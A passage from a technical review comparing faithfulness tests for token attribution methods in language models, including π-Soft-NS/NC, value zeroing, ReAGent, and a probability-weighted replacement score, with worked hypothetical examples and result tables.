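$$\tilde s_i=s_i^{\alpha},\qquad \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

where *m* is the number of tokens. They repeat the test for values of *π* from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve, calling the new measures π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

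Take two hypothetical methods, where each score from B is the square of the score from A:

| Token | A | B | Both after correction to *π* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| capital | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Paris | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| left | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The original Soft-NS test would probably favor A, which keeps nearly twice as many words as B. With *α* = 1.43 for A and 0.71 for B, the two sets of scores become identical, so the methods get the same result. This is reasonable because they rank the tokens in the same order.

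The correction can't make every pair of methods comparable. A score of exactly zero stays at zero for any positive *α*, so a method that gives zero to half the tokens can't reach an average score above 0.5. Even when two methods keep the same average share of tokens, one might keep three tokens with near certainty while the other gives every token a small chance of being kept.

A stricter control would randomly shuffle each method's scores among the tokens and rerun the test. Shuffling would preserve the scores' average and sharpness, so any difference in results would have to come from which tokens scored highly. None of these three studies describes such a control.

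The corrected results also changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, random scores still came second of nine on π-Soft-NS with Llama (0.379), behind Grad-ELLM (0.401), while value zeroing came last (0.221). With Mistral, a model of similar size, random scores had the highest π-Soft-NC (0.548). Huang and Chan suggested that Mistral spreads its attention more widely, so that random masking disrupts it more.

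According to the revised version, random scores perform poorly, no method dominates on π-Soft-NS, where Grad-ELLM had led before, and Grad-ELLM's strength is now π-Soft-NC. The revision averages over 15 random masks, up from three in the first version, which may explain some of these changes. The reversals are a good reason not to rely on small differences in either version.

### Value zeroing and ReAGent against random scores

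The revised version includes both ReAGent and value zeroing. It also adds two older tests, deletion and insertion, which use only the ranking of the tokens, so the size and sharpness of the scores don't affect them. Deletion removes tokens in order of score, 5% at a time, and records how often the model's label changes. Insertion adds them back in the same order. If the scores are good, the label should change early in deletion and return early in insertion, so a higher figure is better for deletion and a lower one for insertion.

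The deletion and insertion figures below are averages over three classification tasks that the models answer in words. The other rows add TellMeWhy and WikiBio, and use the fixed-routing test, in which the model keeps its original attention weights:

| Test and model | Random | ReAGent | Value zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, Llama (higher is better) | 0.231 | 0.237 | 0.286 |
| Deletion, Mistral (higher is better) | 0.238 | 0.233 | 0.283 |
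| Insertion, Llama (lower is better) | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.150 |
| Insertion, Mistral (lower is better) | 0.224 | 0.218 | 0.162 |
| π-Soft-NS, Llama (higher is better) | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.574 |
| π-Soft-NS, Mistral (higher is better) | 0.476 | 0.487 | 0.533 |
| π-Soft-NC, Llama (higher is better) | 0.466 | 0.443 | 0.532 |
| π-Soft-NC, Mistral (higher is better) | 0.602 | 0.622 | 0.609 |

Value zeroing beats random scores in every row, while ReAGent does about the same as random scores in deletion and insertion. ReAGent beats value zeroing only in the last row, and that lead depends on one dataset of film-review sentences, where ReAGent scored 1.262. Without that dataset, the averages are 0.58 for value zeroing, 0.49 for random scores and 0.46 for ReAGent.

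These results may be weak evidence about ReAGent as published, because Huang and Chan cut its settings to save time. They limited it to 32 rounds and two parallel probes, compared with Inseq's defaults of 3,000 and 16. The runs in the ReAGent paper averaged more than 100 rounds for every model, with much shorter prompts. At a replacement rate of 25%, each token is replaced about eight times on average in 32 rounds, but by chance many will be replaced only five or six times and others ten or more. That unevenness alone could distort much of the ranking.

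The film reviews also seem to be longer than the ReAGent paper's prompts. They average about 160 words, judging by the 80 words that random scores kept, while the prompts average 35 to 50 tokens. A long review usually contains many words that suggest the same verdict, so replacing a quarter of them may barely change the prediction, which gives ReAGent little information about which words matter. Even with the reduced settings, ReAGent took 17.5 seconds per review with Llama, so a test with the full settings would have been slow.

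Value zeroing's results are good on average but uneven. On film reviews with Llama, it had the best deletion and insertion figures of all the established methods. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, its insertion figure was 0.190 (lower is better), only slightly better than the 0.209 for random scores. Input × gradient, which multiplies each embedding by its gradient, scored 0.101. A method that is good at finding sentiment words may therefore not find the sentence that answers a question.

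Value zeroing did not clearly beat raw attention either, although it had done so in the BLiMP tests with BERT. On deletion, last-layer attention weights scored 0.276 with Llama and 0.302 with Mistral, while value zeroing scored 0.286 and 0.283. On insertion, the two methods were also close with Llama, and attention did better with Mistral. Value zeroing took 45 seconds per review, compared with 0.3 seconds for attention, and the extra computation brought little benefit, at least on these tasks.

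Huang and Chan tested value zeroing on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, letting the attention change as usual. It scored 0.593 on π-Soft-NS, compared with 0.510 for random scores. On π-Soft-NC, the two were nearly equal, at 0.378 and 0.377. Huang and Chan did not run ReAGent on this model.

Huang and Chan suggest that value zeroing should in theory be the upper bound for deletion and insertion tests that measure changes in probability, because it directly measures how zeroing a token affects the prediction. That description fits occlusion better, since value zeroing compares vectors inside a layer and does not use the prediction. Even occlusion is guaranteed to be best only for the first token removed. If two cues are redundant, occlusion may rank both last, and a method that ranks them first would do better once both are removed.

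### A score based on the model's own probabilities

Shilpika and colleagues average over every word that could replace a token, so they don't have to choose a blank or a second model. The weights for this average take some work to calculate because a text generator reads from left to right and doesn't directly give the probability of a word in the middle of a text.

Bayes' rule solves this. For each word *w* in the vocabulary, the method multiplies the probability of *w* after the earlier text by the probability of the later text after *w*. Dividing by the total over all words gives a weight *B*(*w*), which is high for words that fit on both sides. The score of token *i* for response *r* is then

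$$A_i=\ln\frac{p(r\mid x)}{\sum_w B(w)\,p(r\mid x_{i\to w})}$$

For "She left Paris for Japan's capital," suppose that only three words could fill the place of "Japan", with these invented figures:

| Word | Probability after "She left Paris for" | Probability that "'s capital," follows | Weight | Probability of "Tokyo" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Italy | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
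| London | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

"London" is the most likely next word, but it gets almost no weight because "London's capital" makes little sense. The weighted average probability of "Tokyo" is 0.205, so "Japan" scores ln(0.50/0.205), or 0.89.

This is close to averaging over BERT's suggestions, and it has the same weakness with words that are easy to predict from their neighbours. A token's score can't exceed −ln *B*, where *B* is the weight of the original word. Consistent with this, Shilpika and colleagues found that tokens with scores near zero mostly had low entropy, meaning the surrounding text left few plausible alternatives.

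They also tested the scores by replacing each prompt token with its most likely alternatives, having the model write a new response each time and measuring how much the responses varied. Replacing tokens with scores far from zero, whether positive or negative, tended to produce more varied responses. This is some evidence that the scores identify the tokens a response is sensitive to. But the test uses the same kind of alternatives as the scoring method, so its design partly guarantees a good result.

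One example comes closer to an independent check. A small Llama model gave a muddled response to a question about the Cassini space probe's launch date, which came with a passage about the probe labelled "Passage". The second piece of the word "Passage" had a negative score, which suggested that another label would work better, and one of the likely alternatives pointed to "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model gave a more coherent answer. This single success doesn't show how often the scores would lead to an edit that works.

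Shilpika and colleagues gave seven prompts to eight models of at most 1.7 billion parameters each and used one response per prompt from each model. This sample is large enough to illustrate the score but too small to rank attribution methods. The full calculation also requires many runs. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so scoring a 36-token prompt would take about 1.8 million runs without shortcuts.

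They argue that the score's derivation from the rules of probability is enough to show that it is correct. That argument holds only for the quantity the score defines, just as an occlusion score is exactly right about the effect of one particular blank. It can't establish that leaving a token open is the best way to judge the token's importance.

### Do tests favor methods that resemble them?

A faithfulness test has to perturb the input, and methods that perturb it in the same way as the test seem to have an advantage. The clearest evidence comes from Pham and colleagues, who found that the top-scoring method for BERT classifiers changed with how the test removed words.

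The studies of text generators fit the same pattern, though less conclusively. Noiser adds noise to embeddings and does very well on tests that mask embeddings. Value zeroing holds attention fixed. On the smaller Llama model, where the test also held attention fixed, it had the highest average π-Soft-NC of any method. On the 70-billion-parameter model, where attention could change, it did no better than random scores on that measure. Model size may also have affected the results, so a direct comparison would require running both tests on the same model.

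Fluent test inputs are one possible improvement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use an editor model to rewrite the high-scoring tokens so that the explained model changes its prediction. The more often this works with few changes, the better the scores are judged to be. Because the rewritten texts are fairly close to ordinary text, a change in the prediction is less likely to be caused by damaged input. But the result also depends on how good the editor is, and the test probably favors methods like ReAGent that also use plausible words.

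The pairwise results can't simply be combined into a ranking either. ReAGent and occlusion both beat LIME on average, but that doesn't show which of the two is better. Their leads on LongRA, 5.40 for ReAGent and 3.01 for occlusion, aren't comparable because the first is Soft-NC on older GPT and OPT models and the second is a sum of two measures on newer ones. Walker and Ewetz tested ReAGent and sentence-level occlusion on the same arithmetic problems. Before they traced influence through the reasoning steps, ReAGent was only slightly ahead on Llama 3 8B (0.31 against 0.26), on a measure that favors evenly spread scores.
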